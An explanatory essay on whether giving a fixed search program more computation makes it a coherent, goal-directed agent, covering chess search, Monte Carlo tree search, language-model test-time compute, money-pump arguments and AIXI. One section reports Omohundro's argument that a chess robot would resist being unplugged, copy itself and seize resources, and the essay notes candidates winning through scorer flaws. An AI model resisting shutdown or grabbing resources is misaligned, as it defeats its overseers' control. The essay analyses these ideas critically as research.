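# Whether More Search Turns a Fixed Program into a Coherent, Goal-Directed Agent

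## How search programs use more computation, and what coherence could mean

A chess engine chooses its moves by search. It generates the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to each move, then the replies to those, and plays the move with the best outcome among those it has examined. With more time, it examines more positions and plays better, even though the program hasn't changed. Go programs work similarly. Reasoning language models also solve harder problems when they can write out more intermediate work before answering.

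Suppose someone gives a chess engine a thousand times as long for each move, about a quarter of an hour instead of one second, without changing its code. It will win more games, but it is less obvious whether anything else about it will change. Its judgments might contradict one another less often. Opponents who look for weak spots might find fewer of them. The description "this program plays to win" might fit its moves in odd positions as well as in ordinary ones. People who say that stronger systems become more *coherent* agents usually mean some mixture of these changes, but the engine may only have become better at chess. To tell which has happened, one has to know what the engine does with the extra time.

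### Minimax and alpha-beta

The basic method predates any machine that could use it well. Shannon (1950) observed in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that a machine could in principle play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, then working backward to find out which side, if either, can force a win. In practice, there are too many lines to follow. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give about a thousand possibilities. For a 40-move game, Shannon estimated 10^120 lines of play. At one line per microsecond, a machine would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

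A practical program therefore has to stop early and make an estimate, which programmers call an *evaluation*. Shannon's sample formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. To account for checkmate, it counts 200 for a king, more than everything else together. It also subtracts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. Shannon described these last two coefficients as rough guesses. The score is White's total minus Black's.

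*Minimax* is the rule for using these estimates to choose the current move. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will choose the reply that makes the score lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The table below uses made-up evaluations that give the same three results.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Worth to White |
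|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +2 | −7 |
| C | +5 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

Move C leads to the most attractive position in the table, at +9, but Black chooses the reply and will choose −6. So White plays A. If f(i, j) stands for the evaluation after White's move i and Black's reply j, White is looking for

$$\max_i \min_j f(i,j)$$

One move by one player is a *ply*, so this search is two plies deep. A four-ply search computes max min max min, and the pattern continues as deep as time allows.

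The program can find the best move without looking at every position. It reads the table row by row, from left to right. After row A, White has a guaranteed +1. The first entry in row B is −7, so Black can hold White to −7 or less there, and B is worse than A whatever the other two entries are. In row C, the +5 doesn't rule out the move, but the −6 does, so the program can skip the +9. It has looked at six of the nine positions, and the result would still be A, worth +1, whatever the three skipped numbers were. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the score White has already secured, beta is the matching limit Black has secured, and the program abandons a branch as soon as the two meet or cross.

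How much work pruning saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program takes the rows in the order B, C, A, it has to look at all nine positions, and it still plays A. Hsu (2025), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, works through a larger tree in which the program skips four nodes with one ordering and none with another, but gets the same value at the top both times.

In plain minimax with 30 moves per position, each further ply multiplies the work by 30, so a thousand times the computation adds about two plies. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta examines only about the square root of the number of positions that minimax does, so the same increase adds about four. All the extra computation goes into searching deeper. The evaluation formula applied at the end of each line, the rule for combining the scores, and the definition of a win stay the same.

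Working engines also cut branches based on educated guesses, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe for the leading engine, Stockfish, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Null-move pruning, for instance, assumes that passing would be worse than any real move, which is false in zugzwang, a position where a player would be better off not moving. Unlike alpha-beta, these methods can't prove that a discarded branch did not matter, so extra time in a modern engine adds depth mainly along the lines that the guesses have not cut.

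### Monte Carlo tree search

Plain minimax follows every line to the same depth. *Monte Carlo tree search*, the usual method in Go, adds one position at a time and grows the tree deeper where the results look good. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, divide each round into selection, evaluation and backing up (which they call backpropagation).

In selection, the program starts at the current position and walks down the tree it has built so far. At each position it takes the move a with the highest value of

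$$\bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n(a)}}$$

Here Q̄(a) is the average result of the lines that have gone through move a, n(a) is the number of those lines, N is the number of visits to the position where the program is choosing, and c is a constant set by the programmer. The left-hand term favours moves that have done well. The right-hand term favours moves that have been tried less often, and it shrinks as those moves are tried more. The formula is called UCB1 and comes from the study of how gamblers should divide their coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. The tree search built on it is called UCT.

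For example, a position might have 100 visits, 80 of them to move A with an average of 0.60 and 20 to move B with an average of 0.50. If c is 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The next visit goes to B, even though A has the higher average.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds the position and evaluates it. It can estimate the value by playing the game out with random moves and recording who wins, applying a hand-written formula, or running a neural network. If the game is already over, it uses the actual result.

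The estimate R then travels back up the path. Each position on the way counts one more visit and takes R into its average:

$$\bar{Q} \leftarrow \frac{n\bar{Q} + R}{n+1}, \qquad n \leftarrow n+1$$

If the new visit to B returned 0.92, B's average would go from 0.50 to 0.52. In a two-player game, the program also has to switch the score to the other player's side at every level, because a good result for one player is bad for the other. The program repeats the round until its budget runs out, then plays the move with the highest average or, in some programs, the most visits.

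AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the AI company DeepMind, is one of the programs that go by visits. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The estimate serves for evaluation, and the probabilities enter the selection rule. *PUCT* is the name of that rule, which *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) traces to work by Rosin in 2011 and a later refinement at DeepMind. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, set it beside the older formula. In the same notation it reads

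$$\bar{Q}(a) + C\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where π(a) is the network's probability for move a. Go back to the position with 100 visits, let C be 1, and suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Now A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55. The visit goes to A. Guidance of this kind lets a program get by with far fewer positions: Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second in chess, against 70 million for Stockfish. The same guidance can also starve a good move of visits if the network happens to rate it low.

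A program given a thousand times more time runs about a thousand times more rounds through the same network. These rounds can deepen the search, and each visit to a position also updates an average of the network's evaluations. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over a large part of the tree lets many of the network's errors cancel, whereas minimax carries the largest error up to the root. This is a plausible reason to expect more consistent judgments from longer searches, but they offered it to explain AlphaZero's strength and did not measure consistency. In theory, UCT finds the best move in the limit of unlimited search, but in the worst case the time it needs grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan also constructed games in which UCT chooses worse moves when it searches more. They call this *lookahead pathology*; *search pathology* is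 a plainer name for any case in which searching more makes the chosen move worse.

### How language models spend computation

A language model writes its output one small piece of text at a time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes everything a model could write in response to a prompt as a tree, in which each partial text branches into its possible continuations. *Inference-time compute* is the computation used on this tree when someone runs a trained model. The tree resembles the tree of possible moves in chess, but there is no opponent, and for many tasks no rules determine whether the answer at the end of a branch is right.

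The simplest way to use more computation is to have the model write one longer chain of reasoning. A controlling program can force this by suppressing the signal that would end the text. All the computation goes into a single attempt, so an early mistake can spoil the result unless the model corrects it later in the same text.

Another way to use more computation is to sample many complete answers and choose one. With a vote, the system returns the most common answer. If ten attempts at a sum give 17 six times, 19 three times and 71 once, the output is 17. With a scorer, the system returns the answer with the highest mark, which comes either from a program that checks each answer (for example, by running the code the model wrote) or from a second model that grades it. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one gets a high mark because of a flaw in the scorer. Hariri and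 colleagues cite work in which accuracy first rises and then falls as the number of samples grows.

Search over partial answers is the method most like a chess engine's. The system scores unfinished lines of reasoning, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Some versions use AlphaZero's tree search with few changes. Many systems combine these approaches. When a model works as an agent, using tools to finish a task, the computing budget also covers the actions it takes.

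This variety makes it harder to say what "the system" is. A vote over a hundred samples will usually give the same answer when rerun, even if the individual samples disagree just as much as before. Voting makes the combination of model and vote more consistent without changing the consistency of the model itself. Hariri and colleagues argue for testing the whole arrangement as one system, including the prompt, sampling method, scorer and stopping rule. This seems right for claims about coherence, provided one also says which part of the arrangement makes the answers more consistent.

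### Added search and changed weights

Researchers use "more compute" to mean at least three things. Only one of them, *added search*, leaves the system's code and learned weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) unchanged. With added search, the system works through more positions, samples or reasoning steps before acting. Examples are the engine with a quarter of an hour per move and a language model with a higher limit on the length of its reasoning.

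*Self-play training* is different because it changes the network, although people sometimes describe it as running the same algorithm for longer. AlphaZero's network started from random weights and trained for 700,000 steps. For chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games against itself, with 800 rounds of tree search for each move. The training procedure stayed fixed, but it pushed the network's outputs toward the results of its own searches, so the final program ran the same code as the initial one with very different weights.

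Reinforcement learning can also teach a language model to reason at length. Developers reward the model for good final answers, and training changes its weights so that long, useful reasoning becomes more likely. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. After training, the weights are fixed, so changing the reasoning budget varies only the added search. But a reasoning model with a large budget and an ordinary model with a small one differ in both weights and budget, so a difference in consistency between them could come from either.

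Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, make nearly the same distinction, using the terms "compute" and "update". They count information that the system saves to memory and uses again later as an update, but not the temporary internal states that a model goes through while it writes. By that standard, an agent that keeps a file of notes from one task to the next is a borderline case, because its later behaviour depends on what it did before even though nobody has retrained it. Standard versions of AlphaZero clearly fall under compute. Tamassia and Böhmer point out that these programs discard the search tree after every real move and start a new one, so no plan survives from one move to the next. If such a program seems to follow a plan over twenty moves, it has worked out the plan again at each move.

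### Consistency, exploitability, goal-directedness and scope

*Consistency* is agreement among a system's own judgments where logic requires them to agree, whether or not the judgments are correct. For example, the rules of Go don't depend on the board's orientation, so a position must have the same value after a 90-degree rotation, but a neural network may give the two versions different values. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, dealt with this by applying a random rotation or reflection to each position before the network evaluated it, so that the search averaged over the network's biases.

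A system's *exploitability* is how much more the best possible opponent gains against it than against perfect play. If v is the result that perfect play guarantees and u is the worst result that any opponent can force on the system, its exploitability is v − u. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and chess is a draw with best play, as most people believe, then a program that some opponent can always beat has an exploitability of 1, and a perfect player has an exploitability of 0. Shannon described how a perfect player could use a function that gives the true status of every position to always win from a won position and never lose from a drawn one.

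Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish without losing any, which is strong evidence of how it fares against Stockfish but little evidence of how it would fare against an opponent built to find its particular weaknesses. Nobody can compute the exploitability of a strong chess or Go program exactly, because nobody has the best possible opponent. Researchers can, however, build opponents that beat the program, and each one's results set a lower bound on its exploitability.

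*Goal-directedness* is the extent to which a system's pursuit of some outcome explains and predicts its behaviour across varied situations. An experiment by Tamassia and Böhmer shows why the situations must vary. Their agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid from the upper left corner to the lower right, through a gap in each of two horizontal walls. They train it on mazes where the gaps are at opposite ends, then test it with the gaps moved. On the training mazes, "it heads for the far corner" and "it repeats the usual route" predict the same steps, so watching the agent there cannot show which description is right. In the altered maze, the two descriptions predict different steps. There the network's estimates can send the agent toward a gap that no longer exists. Walking into the wall carries no penalty, so the misleading estimate shrinks only through discounting, the small deduction for each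 step of delay, and the search may waste many rounds on the blocked path.

A large enough search budget would eventually correct this, so added search makes the behaviour fit the goal better with the weights unchanged. The two researchers also changed how the agent uses its budget: it follows its best current estimate without deliberate exploration, keeps its search tree between moves, and cuts off any line that returns to a place it has already been. Each change helped only modestly by itself, but together they made the agent's route nearly optimal even on a small budget. Because these are changes to the code, the improved agent is a different program, and the experiment shows how gains from better design could be mistaken for gains from more computation.

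The *scope* of a search is the set of actions and consequences it can represent. AlphaZero's chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves (64 starting squares times 73 ways of moving a piece), and the rules of chess determine the consequences of each. With a thousand times more search, the program explores longer combinations of those moves, but it cannot find an action outside the encoding, such as distracting the opponent or tampering with the clock. Shannon recommended chess as a first problem for machines partly because both the allowed moves and the goal are sharply defined. A language-model agent that can run commands on a computer has a far wider scope, roughly whatever those commands can do, and neither its allowed actions nor its goal is sharply defined.

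Consistency, low exploitability and goal-directedness are easy to confuse because very strong players tend to have a good deal of all three, but a simple system can have one without the others. Imagine a chess program that scores every position as a draw, including checkmates. Its judgments never contradict one another, so it is consistent. Since all moves tie, it plays the first legal move on its list, a strategy Shannon mentions as an example of making no attempt to play well. Any beginner can beat it, and its moves can't be explained as attempts to reach any outcome.

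A program can have low exploitability without having a goal. For example, if a program plays rock-paper-scissors at random, with equal chances for each choice, no opponent can beat it on average. But when the opponent always plays rock, the program still wins only a third of the rounds and chooses scissors as often as before, so nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is trying to win.

Conversely, a novice at a school chess club who tries for the four-move checkmate in every game is about as goal-directed as a player can be. That goal predicts almost every move, but anyone who knows the defence can exploit it. AlphaGo Zero shows that a player can pursue victory very effectively while relying on a network whose raw evaluations change when someone rotates the board.

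A machine can be goal-directed without searching. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that played the endgame of king and rook against king, and it forced checkmate however its human opponent defended. Within that endgame, the device was goal-directed and had no weakness to exploit. It followed explicit rules instead of searching, which was possible because an endgame with only three pieces is so simple.

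## The view that stronger search becomes a coherent agent

Torres y Quevedo's device pursued checkmate because he built that aim into its rules. Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect systems to become more consistent and single-minded as they become more capable, even if nobody builds them that way. One argument for this depends on systems being able to rewrite themselves. Another depends only on the idea that a system can't achieve anything difficult if it keeps undoing its own work. A program that only gets more time to search cannot rewrite itself, so the first argument does not apply to it.

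### Omohundro's chess robot

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot to make the argument about self-rewriting systems. Omohundro said that, unless its designers were very careful, the robot would act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" and would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

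The argument starts from a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Once the system is powerful enough, those actions include changing its own software. A game-playing robot, for example, has a strong reason to look for a faster algorithm, because one would improve its play in every later game. But a careless change might alter the robot's goal, and by its current standards all its later effort would then be wasted. So the robot also has reasons to study its own workings, write its goal down explicitly and protect that record.

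A self-improving system would find inconsistent preferences among its faults. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles. Competition pushes companies and animals to drop such habits, but only those that a rival is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect its own code can look for every weakness in advance and remove those that are easy enough to fix. Omohundro concluded that it would end up maximising *expected utility*: it would give each outcome a number for how desirable it is, weight the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and choose the action with the highest total. His earlier paper *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) also presents self-improvement as the cause of this convergence.

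A fixed engine cannot speed up its own code, restate its goal or remove an inconsistency from its evaluation, however long it searches. Two of Omohundro's predictions, self-protection and the pursuit of resources, don't require those abilities. Ordinary planning could lead a chess-playing robot to both, because it can't play when it is switched off and can play more with more energy and matter. But an ordinary chess engine's search doesn't include the off switch, so no amount of search would find such a plan.

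### Money pumps

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives the argument that does not require the program to rewrite itself. Its example is a customer who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer has a dollar and is about to receive a slice of mushroom.

| Offer | Customer's slice afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|
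| None yet | Mushroom | $1.00 |
| Pineapple instead, for a penny | Pineapple | $0.99 |
| Onion instead, free | Onion | $0.99 |
| Mushroom instead, free | Mushroom | $0.99 |

After accepting three attractive offers, the customer has paid a penny for the original slice. After a hundred rounds the dollar is gone. Economists and philosophers call such a sequence a *money pump*. The customer has followed a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another available strategy, refusing every offer, would have done strictly better. A customer with any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings from best to worst avoids the loop, so the argument shows only that preferences must not be circular.

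The same reasoning applies to trades between different goods. Yudkowsky's Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges could make all her trades sensible.

Suppose a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Paying $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life, while turning down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, defeats that purpose. To avoid all such mistakes, the administrator has to spend as if each life had a consistent price, apart from complications when an option exceeds the remaining budget. The administrator need not have any price in mind, because Yudkowsky's claim is about how the decisions look from outside.

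This is why people who hold this view expect coherence to come with capability. A difficult goal usually requires many decisions that draw on the same limited time, money or material, and inconsistent decisions waste some of it. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence takes too much computation in complicated problems. But if a machine is much more intelligent than the people observing it, they may be unable to find the remaining waste, so it will look coherent to them. A chess beginner similarly can't find the flaws in a strong engine's play, although a stronger engine might.

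Shannon's evaluation formula assigns consistent values to chess pieces. An engine that uses it has coherent trade-offs between pieces from the start of its search because a programmer specified those values.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Most real choices have uncertain results. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices among gambles fit the expected-utility pattern. Write X ≽ Y if an agent likes gamble X at least as much as gamble Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms:

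- *Completeness*: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, the agent still prefers X when the same chance of some third result Z dilutes both gambles. For every p between 0 and 1, pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z.
- *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to a sure Y, and prefers a sure Y to some other gamble between X and Z.

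An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

$$X \succeq Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)]$$

where 𝔼 is the probability-weighted average. To use Yudkowsky's numbers, let an apple have utility 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take an apple and flip a coin, paying one orange for heads and three plums for tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, so the agent should take it. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would leave all its choices the same.

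The theorem shows that two descriptions of an agent are equivalent, but people often read more into it than that. It doesn't specify what the agent values or require the agent to calculate utilities, and it gives no reason to think that an agent will come to satisfy the axioms when it has more time to think. As Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, it also doesn't refer to money pumps or dominated strategies. Predicting that capable systems will satisfy the axioms therefore requires a further argument for each axiom.

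### AIXI, the limiting case

One can also define an agent that maximises expected utility by construction and ask what it would do with unlimited computation. *AIXI*, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined, joins a fixed search rule to a model that covers every computable environment. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give its action at time t as

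$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that is one guess about how the environment works. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that, given the agent's actions a, would produce every observation o and reward r so far, followed by the future that AIXI is considering. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so the factor 2^−ℓ(q) halves a program's weight for each extra bit, which favours simple explanations.

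The square brackets contain the total reward from now until m steps ahead. The alternating maxima and sums on the left resemble minimax, with an environment in place of an opponent. AIXI uses a rule called *expectimax*, which picks the best action at each step and averages over the environment's possible responses, whereas minimax assumes the worst one.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's observations so far, with lengths of 10 and 12 bits. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/4096, which normalize to probabilities of 80% and 20%. The short program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The long one predicts 0 for left and 3 for right. If AIXI looks one step ahead, the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, so it goes left. If no reward arrives, the short program's prediction was wrong, so that program drops out of the sum and AIXI goes right from then on.

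AIXI's beliefs change with experience, but its formula stays fixed. This shows that, in principle, an agent can pursue a goal across every computable environment without rewriting itself. However, the formula contained both the goal, total reward, and a model of every computable environment from the start. That model gives AIXI a scope that no chess engine has. A chess engine would not gain either the goal or the model by searching further through the rules of chess.

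Even unlimited search can be self-defeating if the horizon m moves forward with the agent. If a prize grows by one unit at each step until the agent takes it, an agent that looks ten steps ahead always finds it best to wait ten more steps, so it never takes the prize. The same is true of an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead. As Veness and colleagues note, AIXI can instead plan to the end of a fixed lifespan, and then it would take the prize at the last step.

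### What happened when researchers approximated AIXI

No computer can evaluate AIXI's formula exactly. Veness and colleagues replaced the full expectimax calculation with a version of UCT, the Monte Carlo tree search from the previous section. They replaced the set of all possible programs with a weighted mixture of *prediction suffix trees*, small models that predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. The agent didn't know the rules of the games it played, so it had to learn what its actions did from observations and rewards.

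One of the games was Tiger, in which a pot of gold is behind one door and a tiger is behind another. Opening the right door earns 10 points and opening the wrong one loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe has an expected score of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching reports, the agent can be about 97% sure and the expected score rises to about +6.7, so a good player gives up points to gather information before opening a door.

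In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30 and the agent starts in a chair. The agent can listen only while seated, but it has to stand up before it can open a door. Other games include small mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random.

The table shows how much experience and search the agent needed for near-optimal play, along with its average reward per step. The last column is for a simpler planner that used the same learned model and number of simulations. This planner tries each possible first action, follows it with random actions and compares the averages.

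| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Reward, tree search | Reward, simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
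| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Veness and colleagues also varied the number of simulations while starting from the same learned model, which comes close to testing the effect of added search alone. A thousand simulations per move gave good results in most games, but the two tiger games needed many more. Near-optimal play in Extended Tiger took 12.6 seconds of search per move.

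Extended Tiger is the only game in which the two planners' scores are far apart. The simpler planner scored −0.97, close to what an agent would get by taking the penalty for listening on every turn and never opening a door. This makes sense, because standing up looks pointless if the actions after it are random. The tree search found the whole sequence of listening, standing and opening, so "it is after the gold" describes its behaviour much better than the simpler planner's. However, the two methods had equal budgets, so the difference doesn't come from more computation. The researchers suspect that in the other seven games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

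The largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could observe only its immediate surroundings. The agent's score rose with both experience and search. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby. The search looked only four steps ahead during learning, so it may have rated all the options there equally.

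These results support part of the argument, since more search made a fixed planning rule better at earning reward when the model was adequate. The researchers did not test whether the agent's judgments agreed with one another or whether an opponent could exploit it. They expected the agent to do poorly in any environment that its suffix trees couldn't predict well. In such an environment, more simulations would bring the agent closer to the best plan for a mistaken model.

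### Does coherence imply a goal?

The best-known objection to the money-pump argument is that capable systems will maximise expected utility, but that this tells us little. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah observes that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to all others. By this standard, the program from the previous section that always plays the first legal move on its list is a perfect maximiser. The pizza customer also counts as coherent if they prefer pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that.

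In response, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, proposes that behaviour is goal-directed when treating it as the pursuit of a goal gives a shorter way to predict it. "It tries to checkmate" is a short description that predicts much of what a strong chess engine does. The utility function for the first-legal-move program only repeats the program's rule, so it doesn't make prediction any simpler. This proposal fits the meaning of goal-directedness used here, but it concedes Shah's logical point, since the short description has to come from evidence about the system and not from the theorem.

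Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments can change what is likely without ruling anything out. In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership to add morning classes, then accepts a discount of $1 a week for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes. If the mechanism inside the program gives weight to saving money and to better memberships, but applies those weights inconsistently, this is real waste that someone could notice and correct, even though somebody could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.

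Grace points out that arguments for coherence don't change an incoherent system by themselves, so something has to respond to the waste its incoherence causes. The system might reform its own preferences, designers or a selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might outcompete incoherent ones. Grace expects the result to resemble the original system with less internal conflict, and therefore to be more goal-directed on average.

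The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and *AI prediction case study 5* uses humans as a counterexample to Omohundro's claim that almost any capable system would have these drives. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

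### Do incoherent agents have to lose?

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that theorems show that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists and that the argument fails to establish completeness. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar. Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*, and an agent with one violates completeness.

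In a money pump for such agents, the agent swaps the egg and a dollar for the album, then swaps the album for the egg alone. It has lost a dollar without choosing anything it liked less than what it held. But its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it keeps the album. If the agent knows the coming offers, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never requires it to act against its preferences.

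A commenter on Thornley's post replied with a theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any situation to any other, and no circular series of moves extracts money from it. Then if it would pay to move from situation w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, it would not move back from w₃ to w₁ even for free. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, and avoiding those is much weaker than maximising expected utility. The commenter replied that an English summary of a theorem can't list every assumption. By the end they largely agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

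Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict behaviour, but finds a gap in the argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or a far smaller one, which may be unwise but doesn't guarantee a loss.

Bales also doubts that capable systems would remove every weakness they could. Company boards face ruthless competition and still vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Money pumps matter only if someone is able and willing to run them, and the effort of guarding against them all could go into something more useful. Bales concludes that pressure toward competence will probably push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation,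 but not necessarily very close.

### What survives for a program that cannot change itself

In Omohundro's account, a system becomes rational by modifying itself, which a fixed program cannot do. The pressure Grace describes applies mostly before the program becomes fixed. Training that scores a system on results will penalise going in circles, and developers will discard versions that waste money, but both produce a different program. Bales finds it unclear whether AI systems would modify themselves, and likewise rests the case for coherence on development pressure. These are reasons to expect coherence from training and selection, but they don't show that a finished program becomes more coherent when someone gives it more time.

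Added search can still prevent some self-defeating choices. Suppose the pizza customer considers all three offers before answering the first. The customer would swap onion for mushroom at the last offer, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom, which the customer likes less than pineapple. The customer therefore pays a penny for the pineapple and then refuses the onion. Looking three steps ahead prevents the money pump, even though the customer's preferences are still circular.

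Another set of offers defeats this foresight. The customer can buy onion now for a penny or wait. After waiting, the customer can take pineapple for free or wait again for a free choice between mushroom and onion. The customer would choose mushroom at the end, and so would take pineapple in the middle. At the start, it therefore seems worth a penny to get onion instead of pineapple, even though onion is free at the end. The customer has already considered every branch, so only different preferences, not further search, would prevent the loss.

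A conventional chess engine compares positions by a single number, so its preferences among them can't be circular. Its inconsistencies arise between one search and the next, for example when it rates a position as winning and then, after the moves it expected, rates the resulting position as lost. These inconsistencies would disappear if it could search every line to the end of the game, because each position's value would equal the best value the player to move could reach from it. The engine would then be Shannon's perfect player. This supports a conditional version of the view, that enough search leads a program with a single consistent score and an accurate model to pursue that score coherently within the model. Even for such a program, more search doesn't always bring it closer to coherence, as the games with search pathology show. The conclusion may not apply to a language model, because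 nothing guarantees that its answers come from a single score.

A commenter on *Contra strong coherence* cites AlphaZero as an existing specialised agent because it reliably wins at Go and doesn't get distracted. The description is fair, but it is weak evidence that search made AlphaZero single-minded. The rules of Go define winning, training shaped the network around winning, and nothing within the program's scope could distract it, however much it searches.

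## The view that search stays inside its model and its objective

However long AlphaZero searched, it could consider only the moves and positions that the rules of its game allowed. Some writers think a similar limit holds for search in general. They accept that more search makes a program better at its task, and perhaps more consistent, but see no reason it would give the program aims that its model and objective lacked.

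### Chess with unlimited computation

Suppose an alpha-beta program has unlimited time and memory, so it never has to stop early and estimate. The rules of chess end a game as a draw after a long enough run of moves without a capture or a pawn move, so every line finishes eventually. The program can score each finish as +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win. If sₐ is the position that follows move a in position s, the value of s is

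$$V(s)=\begin{cases}\text{the result of the game} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here s includes the facts about earlier moves that the rules depend on, such as whether a king has moved. Alpha-beta returns this exact value for any position it starts from.

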